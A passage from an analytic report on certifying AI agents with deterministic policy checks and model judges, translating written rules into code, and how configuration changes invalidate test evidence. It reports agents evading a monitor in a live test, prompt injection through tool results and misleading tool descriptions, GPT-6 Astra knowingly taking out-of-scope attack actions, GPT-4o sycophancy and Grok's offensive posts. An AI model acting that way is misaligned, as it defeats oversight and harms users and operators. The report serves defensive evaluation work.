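In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the cancellation check uses the database rather than what the customer says. But blocking a call doesn't ensure that the agent finds another way to complete the task. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

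In a smaller experiment with gpt-5.2, a stronger model, the same checks raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test. The checks intervened in 43 of 250 attempts, and three of the tasks where they intervened went worse than before. An assessor could reuse the evidence that the cancellation check refuses ineligible cancellations, whichever model proposes them, but would need to measure the effect on completed work and the number of false blocks again for each new model.

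### Tools that already refuse forbidden calls

Reddy and colleagues also ran two negative controls, tests in which they had reason to expect little benefit. On eight retail tasks from τ²-bench, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without checks and 37 with them, a difference that could be chance. The retail tools already enforce many of the policy's conditions. If the agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool changes nothing and returns an error, so the agent can correct itself. A check in front of the tool refuses a call that would have failed anyway. Checks can also do harm. A mistake in one retail check blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

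The other control used BFCL, a benchmark for calling functions correctly. A check for calls that did not fit the available tools was never triggered in 200 cases. The success rate was 52.5% without the check and 51.0% with it.

The refund agent would behave similarly if the payment service itself refused unapproved refunds of $500 or more. The gateway's $500 rule would then usually add little, but it would still protect the retailer if an update to the payment service removed the limit.

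However, success rates can hide violations. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested software that compiles a written policy into deterministic checks. On the retail tasks, the success rate was roughly the same with and without the checks, but 52 of 239 successful runs contained a violation without them, compared with 11 of 229 with them. In most of the 52, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" may cover several changes announced together, the checks no longer produce a clear increase in successful runs without violations. Evidently, the retail tools enforce rules about orders but not about confirmation, and the benchmark's scoring does not check for confirmation either.

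### Tether on recorded coding work

Tether tries each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Sistla and colleagues tested it by replaying commands from two benchmarks of recorded agent runs and recording whether it blocked anything. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on larger services. In the harmless runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in the adversarial runs it also had a harmful side task.

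Tether stopped all 344 in-scope adversarial runs. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 on LinuxArena (5.0%). These rates are per run, so they are not comparable with Ray's per-call rates.

Sistla and colleagues counted a run as in scope only if they could replay it from start to finish, every action ran in the foreground, and Tether could capture and interpret each action. The 100% figure therefore applies to runs selected to fit what Tether can observe. Of the out-of-scope runs that they could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by banning background processes and database access, but this would also block harmless work that needs them. These percentages don't show what share of all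 runs was out of scope.

The developers also tuned the rules on the benchmarks. They had a language model propose a policy, tried it on recorded runs, and revised it until it met their safety requirements without blocking too much harmless work. Each task's description then determined which files and sites the agent could use. False blocks may well be more common on work the developers haven't seen.

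The 74 blocked harmless runs may not all count as errors. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted a site that the task did not mention. Sistla and colleagues think these 57 blocks were correct. The other 17 resulted from broad file searches, which Tether treats too cautiously. If only those 17 are errors, the overall error rate falls from 4.7% to 1.1%.

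A recorded agent can't react to being blocked, so Sistla and colleagues also ran a live test in which they told an agent to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version of Tether and in none against the third version, after the developers fixed gaps in how it traced commands. The live test had only ten tasks, but it is a reason to name the monitor's version in a certificate as well as the policy's, because the tracing software caused the early version's failures.

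### Progent and rules written for each request

*Progent* (2025) presents another rule language for tool calls. The operator can write the rules by hand or have a language model draft them for each user request and update them as the agent works. Either way, software applies the rules deterministically. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without the system, 0% with handwritten rules and 1.0% with model-written rules. The model-written rules reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 79.4% to 76.3%.

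*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Hostile instructions in a tool result may lead the model that updates the rules to loosen them.

Yu and colleagues ran the model-written version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different agent model and got a less favourable result. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without protection, 5.6% with Progent and 0% with NOMOS. The agent completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks without protection, 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS. With only 16 ordinary tasks, the gap between the two systems' completion rates could be due to chance.

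Progent's remaining failures came from requests that did not name the recipient's account, such as a request to pay a bill. A model drafting rules from such a request cannot specify the correct account. NOMOS took its rule from the bank's written policy, which allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. This rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account but also blocked one legitimate bill payment. In 8 of 288 cases, the agent responded to an attacker's payment request by paying someone in the user's payment history. NOMOS allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks.

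Yu and colleagues were comparing their own system with a competitor, Progent, and could not rerun the version of Progent that used handwritten rules because its public code did not include them. Their experiment is more useful for explaining why a rule written for one request can fail than for ranking the two systems.

### Deterministic checks and model judges on the same tasks

Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, the model judge in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on the same recorded runs, using Claude Sonnet 5. They tried it with its default settings and with Tether's policy added. On MonitoringBenchHonest, both versions missed more attacks than Tether and blocked far more harmless work. On LinuxArena, the version with the policy missed only 2 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, about a third of Tether's rate. An operator who especially wants to avoid interruptions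 could reasonably prefer the judge there. But the judge's verdicts sometimes changed when a run was repeated, and it could not determine from a command what a script would do.

The choice of runs favoured Tether because the comparison included only runs within Tether's scope. The comparison left out runs that required a judgement about content, where a judge might have caught attacks that Tether can't.

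Yu and colleagues compared their compiled rules with a model judge that read the whole conversation before each change to an airline booking. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks on average with the rules and 47.2% with the judge. It completed 32% of tasks in all five attempts with the rules and 38% with the judge. Neither difference was statistically significant. The judge raised the average length of a run from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 runs, while the rules took microseconds per decision. With a locally hosted model as the judge, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16%. Operators should therefore treat a new judge model as a configuration change, even if the agent and the policy stay the same.

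*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSpec and NeMo Guardrails, the latter set up as a model judge, with four agent models. On airline and retail tasks, AgentSpec left fewer violations than the judge with every model. On 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and the command line, AgentSpec left more violations than the judge with three of the four models. For every model, both systems lowered the share of retail tasks completed without a violation, which fits Reddy and colleagues' finding that checks add little there.

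He and colleagues' own system, Soteria, had no violations on any task. It checks a plan against formal rules before the agent calls any tool, then checks each call as the agent works. But He and colleagues scored all the systems against the rules that Soteria enforces, and they corrected and extended those rules while auditing the results, so Soteria was nearly guaranteed to have zero violations. AgentSpec's violations probably reflect differences between its rules and the scoring rules more than failures of enforcement.

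A more informative experiment tested Soteria on the airline tasks with parts removed. With a checked plan but no runtime check, agents using GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations and agents using Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the runtime check eliminated these violations, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. The plan helps with obligations, such as reading a file back after writing it, because Soteria can reject a plan that omits the step.

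### Which results can be compared

| Study and tasks | Measure | No check | Deterministic check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code | Attempts to run code that the rules flagged | Not applicable | 79% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Hazardous instructions carried out, by category | 0–79% | 0% | Not tested |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, gpt-4o-mini | Tasks completed | 29.6% | 42.0% | Not tested |
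| Reddy and colleagues, airline, gpt-5.2 | Tasks completed | 61.2% | 71.6% | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| He and colleagues, airline, four models | Violations in 50 tasks | 11–29 | 7–21 (AgentSpec) | 11–25 |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | Successful attacks | 46.5% | 5.6% (Progent), 0% (NOMOS) | Not tested |
| Sistla and colleagues, MonitoringBenchHonest | Adversarial runs blocked | Not applicable | 100% | 86.9% default, 82.4% with policy |
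| Sistla and colleagues, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked | Not applicable | 2.3% | 35.3% default, 14.7% with policy |
| Sistla and colleagues, LinuxArena | Adversarial runs blocked | Not applicable | 100% | 97.9% default, 98.6% with policy |
| Sistla and colleagues, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked | Not applicable | 5.0% | 5.7% default, 1.7% with policy |

Most figures are comparable only within a row, where they come from the same tasks. A flagged program, a completed booking and a blocked attack are different outcomes, and a rule set that does well on one may do badly on another.

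The airline studies come closest to testing the same thing, since all three groups used τ²-bench. Deterministic checks raised success for both models Reddy and colleagues tested. They also raised it in Yu and colleagues' test, though the gain on single attempts was not statistically significant. AgentSpec raised the share of tasks completed without a violation for three of the four models He and colleagues tested. These results from separate groups are fairly consistent support for such checks, but they all come from one set of tasks with unusually permissive tools. The sizes of the gains are not comparable, because the groups used different agents and rules.

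These results support using deterministic checks wherever the records contain the facts a rule needs, as they do for cancellations and refund amounts. The checks take little compute, work the same way whichever model runs the agent, and let an auditor find a bad one by counting its false blocks. But as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness", as the baggage check shows.

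The case for a model judge is strongest for rules like Ray's personal-data rule. In ToolGuardian's tests, a language model applied a policy well when it received prepared facts instead of raw code, along with a fixed format for its answer. An operator could have software gather the facts and leave only the rest to the judge.

Violations of this kind are also harder to measure. *LEANGUARD* (2026) separates violations of formal rules, which software can identify exactly by replaying a run, from those that only a model judge flags. It treats the rates of judge-flagged violations as approximate because the judge can overlook evidence and runs on the same model as one of the agents it grades. The retailer could check the payment records to see whether its $500 limit was followed, but people would have to read and label a sample of the emails to find out how often a judge misses personal data.

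## What experiments show about turning written rules into code

Developers wrote many of the rules in those experiments by hand. An operator with a long staff handbook would rather have software translate it into code. Language models can draft that code, a task researchers call autoformalization, but the draft can run without errors and still allow something the handbook forbids.

### What one sentence leaves open

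Suppose the retailer's handbook says "large refunds need a manager's approval". Staff can follow this sentence because they know roughly what it means and can ask when they don't. Before a policy engine can apply it, someone has to decide:

- what amount counts as large, and whether a refund of exactly that amount does
- how to treat refunds in other currencies
- whether two refunds of $300 on one order count as one refund of $600
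- what record proves approval, and whether one approval covers one refund or several
- whether any manager may approve, or only the manager of the shop that took the order
- whether the agent may issue smaller refunds, which the sentence doesn't mention.

Some of these decisions affect the schema, the list of facts that rules can refer to. *AutoCedar*, a paper on a system for drafting Cedar rules, gives the example of a music app that lets band members download tracks. If the schema records only that a user is a band member, a member of one band can download another band's album. A better schema links each track to its album, band and members. No later check can detect the wrong choice, because every later check uses the same schema. Similarly, if the retailer's schema records only that someone is a manager, no rule can require the manager of a particular shop.

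The last item on the list concerns cases the document doesn't mention. AutoCedar calls a list of permitted cases exhaustive if everything else is forbidden, and open if the text leaves other cases undecided. When the document doesn't specify which, the system refers the question to a reviewer, who may be a person or another language model.

### The generate-and-check loop

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a typical loop:

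1. Software builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and drafts Cedar rules.
3. A validator and static analysis reject drafts with syntax errors, unknown fields, conflicting rules or rules that have no effect. The errors go back to the model, which can retry up to three times.
4. A second language model compares the rules with the original text, and its objections also go back to the first.
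5. The policy engine loads the finished rules.

For the refund sentence, a first draft might test a field called `total` when the tool's field is called `amount`. The validator reports the unknown field, and the next draft corrects it. But if the draft sets the limit at $5,000 instead of $500, neither the validator nor the static analysis detects the error. Only the second model might catch it, and that model can make mistakes too.

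AWS offers a similar service in AgentCore, which drafts a Cedar rule from an administrator's description in ordinary language. According to *AutoCedar*, AgentCore doesn't check the draft against a separate target that a reviewer has approved for each requirement, so the $5,000 limit could go undetected.

### Valid, complete and faithful

A translation has to meet three standards. The code must be valid, so that the engine can run it. It must also have what Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that at least one rule represents each relevant requirement in the text. Faithfulness means that the text justifies each rule. Suppose the handbook requires a manager's approval for refunds of $500 or more and also forbids refunds on gift cards:

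| Draft | Valid | Covers both clauses | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells the amount field | No | Not yet testable | Not yet testable |
| Codes only the $500 limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Codes both, but accepts approval from any employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Codes both correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Results for one standard are weak evidence about the others. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* tested its rule-generating loop on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier team had coded 23 of those rules by hand. In one test, the generated rules blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks, although none of those runs violated the 23 handwritten rules. The paper takes this as evidence that the loop covered more of the policy than the handwritten rules did.

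That may well be true, but the paper doesn't count how many of the 88 rules the code covers, and it has no reference answers to show which blocks were correct. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired in its tests, 14 came from the earlier team's server code, not the policy text. Across three versions of the agent, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, nearly as many as a ban on all changes would have blocked. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Both are sensible, but the replay doesn't show whether an agent would adapt to them and finish its work.

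### AutoCedar's approved target

AutoCedar adds a step before the model writes any policy. It breaks the document into small conditions, each linked to its source sentence, and shows them to the reviewer one at a time in plain English. From the approved conditions, software calculates floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow. Let L be everything in the floors for one kind of action, U everything within the ceilings, and P everything the final policy allows. The solver then has to prove:

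L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. For the refund agent, L might contain a $700 refund with a valid approval, and U would exclude a $700 refund without one. If P allows the unapproved refund, the solver returns it as a counterexample, and the model is told to tighten the policy. If P denies the approved refund, the model is told to loosen the policy. The target stays fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening the test.

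These instructions helped in an experiment on 100 tasks with ready-made targets. The model met 85 targets when it saw only the text and the schema, and 84 when it also saw the target but had one attempt. It met 94 when it could retry using the verifier's ordinary error messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions. On the full benchmark, AutoCedar met the target in all 221 tasks, averaging fewer than three attempts and less than five cents per task. A perfect score on ready-made targets shows that a model can write code to a formal specification, but not whether AutoCedar can derive the right specification from a document.

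Two other experiments tested that. In the first, AutoCedar and direct generation (asking the same model for a policy) each received 200 written requirements with a correct schema. The researchers counted a policy as correct only if the solver proved that it allowed exactly the same requests as a hidden reference policy. In the second, the two methods produced their own schemas and policies from three existing sets of requirements, for healthcare, course registration and conference management. The researchers then tested the results with 316 requests.

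| Measure | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a policy, of 200 cases | 200 | 197 |
| Policy equivalent to the reference, of 200 cases | 132 (66%) | 178 (89%) |
| Requests that the schema could express, of 316 | 253 | 270 |
| Requests decided correctly, of 316 | 109 | 268 |

Direct generation did worst on the healthcare requirements. Its schema could express 189 of the 208 requests, slightly more than AutoCedar's, but its policy decided only 51 correctly. It used generic resources and broad actions, which can describe almost any request but make it hard to separate cases that the rules treat differently.

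AutoCedar returned 19 wrong policies, each of which had passed every check against a target that was itself wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow at least one request that the reference denied. Most of the errors therefore granted access that should have been denied, which customers are unlikely to complain about.

Accuracy on a real handbook could be lower. A language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, so they are more explicit than most company documents. *AutoCedar* also doesn't yet report how well the method works with people as reviewers.

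For re-certification, the links between sentences and conditions may matter as much as the accuracy. If a reviewer finds that a condition is wrong, AutoCedar withdraws only that condition's approval, recalculates the target and checks the new policy against the whole target. An assessor could use the same links to find which approvals an edit affects.

### Blind back-translation

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their policies in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from recorded ones. One of their rules is:

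```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The monitor blocks any action that sends data outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Other rules trace this dependence back through any number of earlier messages and tool results.

Enforcement worked fairly well with handwritten policies. Averaged over three models, the success rate on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

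To generate such policies from text, the researchers first split the text into numbered requirements. Each Datalog rule must cite the requirement it came from, and each requirement must have at least one rule. This catches omitted requirements and rules without a stated source, but not rules that cite the right requirement and misstate it.

Blind back-translation is meant to catch those misstatements. A language model receives a rule and its clause number, but not the original sentence, and describes in ordinary language what the rule does. The description is then compared with the sentence. If the generated refund rule required both a manager's approval and a reason from the customer, the description would mention the reason, which is missing from the handbook sentence. The original sentence is withheld because a reader who knows what a rule is supposed to mean may read that meaning into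 ambiguous code.

As a last check, the software records the agent at work without enforcement and uses a model to judge which of the agent's calls broke the written policy. It then revises the rules until they match the model's verdicts, except those it finds mistaken.

Palumbo and colleagues ran this process five times on the airline policy and tested each resulting policy in 15 runs across three new tasks. Two of the five succeeded in every run, as the handwritten policy did. The other three succeeded in 93%, 87% and 67% of runs, although all five had agreed with the judge on every recorded call.

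Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations in the same task. The airline allows a cancellation if any one of several conditions is met, including a business-class ticket or a booking made within the past 24 hours. Customers need a covered reason, such as illness, only when they rely on travel insurance, but the faulty translation required one for every cancellation.

The judge could not have exposed this mistake, because all three attempted cancellations in the recorded runs violated the policy. Even a rule that banned every cancellation would have matched its verdict each time. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so they could share a misreading. Back-translation should have revealed the extra condition, but the faulty rule got through anyway. The method is sensible, but Palumbo and colleagues don't report how often it catches errors.

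The five runs started from the same text and produced policies that behaved differently. If the retailer runs its handbook through such a process again, it may get a different policy even if the handbook hasn't changed. An operator who regenerates the code should therefore treat the result as a new policy set.

### The rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, they gave it ten safety guidelines and 25 of the 250 risky cases as examples, then tested the rules on the rest. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. By the usual definitions, these are:

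precision = hazardous actions stopped / all actions stopped

recall = hazardous actions stopped / all hazardous actions

Out of 100 hazardous actions, the rules would then stop about 71 and miss 29, and they would also stop about 3 harmless actions. An operator who saw only the precision might conclude that the rules were nearly perfect, because nearly every intervention would be justified and the 29 missed actions would not appear in the record of interventions.

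The misses are also systematic. One rule was supposed to prevent the robot from misplacing a lit candle but never checked whether the candle was lit. Another did not treat a kettle filled with wine as unsafe to heat. The average would therefore greatly understate the risk in a household with many candles.

However, Wang and colleagues report these figures inconsistently. They also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened. That share is normally called recall, which they give as 70.96%. The rules may therefore miss about 4 or about 29 hazards in every 100, and an operator should plan for the worse figure until somebody repeats the test.

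The generated rules also had gaps in the other two settings. They caught 87.26% of risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. They prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. One rule meant to limit speed in fog or rain applied only to the fast lane.

### What a solver can and cannot secure

As the $500 rule showed, a solver can't compare code with what a manager meant, so mathematical checking alone doesn't make a translation trustworthy, though vendors sometimes suggest it does. In AutoCedar's notation, the solver can prove that L ⊆ P ⊆ U. If I is the set of requests that the company intends to allow, P can equal I only if L ⊆ I ⊆ U, which the solver can't test. When the list of permitted cases is exhaustive, L and U are identical, and the solver proves that the policy matches the target exactly, including any mistakes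 in the target.

The solver correctly certified all 19 wrong policies, which is direct evidence against the claim. The researchers could detect the errors only because they had reference policies. A retailer has no reference policies, and wouldn't need the translation if it did.

Somebody who knows the business therefore has to supply the intended meaning. Most managers can do this better by deciding concrete cases than by reviewing code. They could decide, for example, whether to allow a refund of exactly $500, two refunds of $300 on one order, or an approval by another shop's manager. If two models translate the handbook independently, a solver can look for a request that one draft allows and the other denies, and a manager can then decide which draft is right. This would miss errors that both drafts share, so the retailer would still need test cases written by someone who hasn't seen either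 draft. Those cases should include actions the agent must be able to take as well as ones it must not. The airline translation blocked legitimate cancellations because the recorded runs contained none.

### Rules that resist coding

Some rules can't become deterministic code because, like Ray's personal-data rule, they depend on what a text means. Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant that may tell a man's boss when the man is free but not why he is busy. Its first reply mentioned medical appointments and dinner with his parents. A Datalog rule passed the reply to a language model, which rejected it, and the assistant then gave only the times. If the model overlooks a cleverly worded reason, private information gets out, and the researchers don't know how often that would happen under attack. The same system has a rule that project data may reach a client only after a vice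 president approves, which the monitor can check without interpreting any text by looking for a recorded approval.

Other rules concern actions that never reach the enforcement point. One AgentDojo attack succeeds if the agent recommends the attacker's hotel in its final answer. The agent makes no tool call, so Palumbo and colleagues' monitor had nothing to block. The retailer would have the same problem enforcing a rule against promising refunds the agent can't issue, unless it also checked the agent's messages.

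Vague rules cause a different problem, because a model will usually write code for them anyway. When o1 was given a guideline against pouring liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. If the handbook allows goodwill refunds "where appropriate", a model could set a limit of $25 per customer per year. The engine could enforce that limit exactly, but the handbook doesn't contain it. A manager would have to adopt it as a new rule before an assessor could test the agent against it.

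## What tests and incidents show about changed configurations

Regenerating a policy set is only one of the changes that can leave an assessor with evidence about a configuration that is no longer running. Researchers can find out how much of that evidence still applies by changing one part, holding the rest fixed and measuring again. In an early study of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of language models released a few months apart and found that a service could behave quite differently under the same name.

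Such experiments on whole agents are still scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and counted 105 about behaviour but only 14 about whether results stay valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of published research on each subject, not its quality.

### Testing how an agent chooses its tools

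In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) changed several parts of one system separately. Their method, LLMCert-T, tests agents that have too many tools to show the model at once. A program called a retriever ranks all the tools by how well they match the user's request and shortlists the best ten. A language model then picks one, judging mainly by the names and descriptions the tools' publishers wrote.

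The two most relevant tests are the distractor test, which adds tools that look more authoritative than the right one but don't do the job, and the saturation test, which adds near-copies of the right tool to crowd it off the shortlist. In one distractor case, the user wanted to book a meeting room, and the model chose a fake tool labelled "official" over the real booking tool in nine out of ten rounds.

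Each trial has up to ten rounds with five added tools per round. After each round, a second language model sees which tool the agent picked and writes five replacements meant to be more tempting. The agent passes the trial only if it chooses correctly every time:

Z = J₁ × J₂ × … × J₁₀

Here Jᵣ is 1 if the choice in round r is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one mistake makes Z zero. If the agent passes s of n trials, the reported bound p_u is the solution of:

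Pr(at most s passes in n trials, if the true pass rate is p_u) = 0.05

In the main run, the agent passed about 180 of 1,000 distractor trials, so Yeon and colleagues can state with 95% confidence that its true pass rate is no higher than 20%.

They call this upper bound on the pass rate a certificate, but unlike an assessor's certificate, it can only show that an agent does badly. If the bound is 0.90, the true pass rate could still be far below 90%. An assessor who wanted to vouch for the agent would need a lower bound.

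### Adding a thousand harmless tools

Yeon and colleagues then enlarged a pool of 300 tools to 1,300 by adding harmless ones. The distractor bound fell from 0.19 to 0.17 and the saturation bound from 0.22 to 0.19. They describe this as gradual degradation, although two pool sizes are too few to show whether the decline is gradual. If each figure comes from 1,000 trials, as most in the study do, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance. A separate run with 500 tools gave a distractor bound of 0.16, slightly lower than the bound for 1,300.

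The result is weak evidence that operators can add tools freely. The shortlist still had ten places, so a new tool could affect the model's choice only if the retriever ranked it among the ten best for some request. Most of the thousand additions probably never reached the model. The agent was also failing more than four-fifths of the trials before the expansion, which left little room for it to get worse. The comparison doesn't include the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests, where a decline would have been easier to see.

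The wording of the added tools matters more than their number. On another pool, the bound was 0.81 with no added tools and fell to 0.50 after a single round with five distractors. Yeon and colleagues treat the result as conditional on a fixed pool. They call for re-evaluation after substantive changes, with a less resource-intensive screening test to decide when.

The refund agent has three tools and no retriever. If the retailer added the store-credit tool, the model would receive it with every request, so the experiment with 1,300 tools doesn't show what effect the addition would have.

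### Changing the software, the prompt or the training

Other changes in the same study moved the bounds further. The first two rows use the pool from the expansion test, and the others use tools from the BFCL benchmark. A higher bound is better.

| Part changed | Change | Distractor bound | Saturation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool pool | 300 to 1,300 tools | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| Shortlist | 10 to 5 tools | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.08 |
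| Retriever | Matching by meaning to matching by keyword | 0.20 → 0.10 | Not reported |
| Surrounding software | One agent to four agents in LangGraph | 0.20 → 0.08 | Not reported |
| Surrounding software | One agent to four in AutoGen, with structured messages | 0.20 → 0.37 | Not reported |
| Prompt format | Separating trusted from untrusted text (StruQ) | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | Training against prompt injection (SecAlign) | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.33 |

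Shortening the shortlist to five places slightly improved the distractor result but caused a large loss on the other test, because near-copies crowd out the right tool more easily when there are fewer places. An operator who ran only the distractor test would record a small improvement and miss the loss.

Changes to the surrounding software are more troubling. LangGraph and AutoGen are toolkits for coordinating several agents. Across the five set-ups that Yeon and colleagues compared, accuracy with no added tools stayed between 0.72 and 0.80, but the distractor bound ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. Someone who repeated only the ordinary tasks after changing toolkits might see almost no difference. The experiment doesn't show which toolkit feature caused the variation in the bound, since moving from one agent to four also changes the number of model calls and the text each model reads.

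The two defences in the last rows helped, but part of the gain depended on the attacker not knowing about them. When the model that writes the misleading tools took the defence into account, the distractor bound with SecAlign fell from 0.30 to 0.24. A retriever designed to remove near-copies had raised the saturation bound from 0.20 to 0.45, but the informed attacker lowered it to 0.24. If an assessor credits an agent with such a defence, the evidence should include attacks designed to get around it.

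### Changing the model

Replacing the model that chooses the tools made little difference to results on the two hardest tests. Yeon and colleagues tried four models from different developers, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. All four chose the right tool for 71% to 77% of requests when the pool contained no added tools, and all had distractor and saturation bounds of around 0.20. They varied more on a test of whether the agent picks tools that need administrator rights. Vulnerability to misleading descriptions therefore seems common among small models, but the study did not compare successive releases of the same model.

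The researchers also saved the misleading tools written against one model and tried them on others. The distractor bounds ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, compared with about 0.20 when the attacker worked against the model itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the saved tools seem to have had one chance to mislead each new model instead of ten. Old attacks are still useful for quickly testing a replacement model, because they can expose a weakness it shares with the old one. But withstanding them is weaker evidence than withstanding attacks written for the replacement.

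For successive versions of one company's model, two sets of tests point in opposite directions. OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the reverse in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the institute's figures for how often each model completed an attack that its task did not authorise:

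| Model | Runs with a completed unauthorised attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra sometimes continued after its instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway.

Both sets of results could be correct. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. The measure also counts completed attacks, so a model that attempts attacks no more often than its predecessor but succeeds more often would have a higher rate. OpenAI's suite covers other situations. An assessor therefore can't apply a finding that a new version "stays in scope better" to an operator's own tasks without testing the version on those tasks.

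Deterministic checks are less exposed to such differences, and Reddy and colleagues' airline checks raised success with both models they tried.

### An update that passed its tests

Such experiments cover only the failures that someone thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that passed its tests but failed in use. The company released the update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

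The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

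OpenAI tested the changes in combination. Its usual process merges separate changes into one model and evaluates that model before launch. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

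Early use and user feedback made the problem clear within two days. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, which it says reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the earlier version the next day.

If each of the seven parts of the refund agent's configuration had one change waiting, there would be 127 possible combinations of one or more changes. The retailer can't test them all, so it should test the combination it intends to run. But that test can still omit the behaviour that changes, as happened with GPT-4o. A more agreeable model might refund more customers just because they insist, while every refund stays below $500 and the tone of the agent's emails improves.

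### Old instructions added by new code

The software around a model can also change the model's input while the model itself stays the same. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that supplied text to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update reactivated outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Wccftech also quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

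Engadget's extracts mention no test before the update. They begin on the morning of 8 July, when xAI noticed undesired replies that were already public. The company then ran ablations, which remove one element at a time to see which one matters, and traced the behaviour to three passages in Grok's instructions. One told Grok not to worry about giving offence, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok followed these instructions at the expense of its core values and repeated the extremism of earlier posts in a thread.

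*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes another change, made over the weekend of 4 July, when xAI edited Grok's public instructions to tell the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The offensive posts also followed that edit, so either change or both could have contributed. xAI's ablations are stronger evidence than the order of events, but the company ran them on its own product, and the extracts give no figures that an outsider could check.

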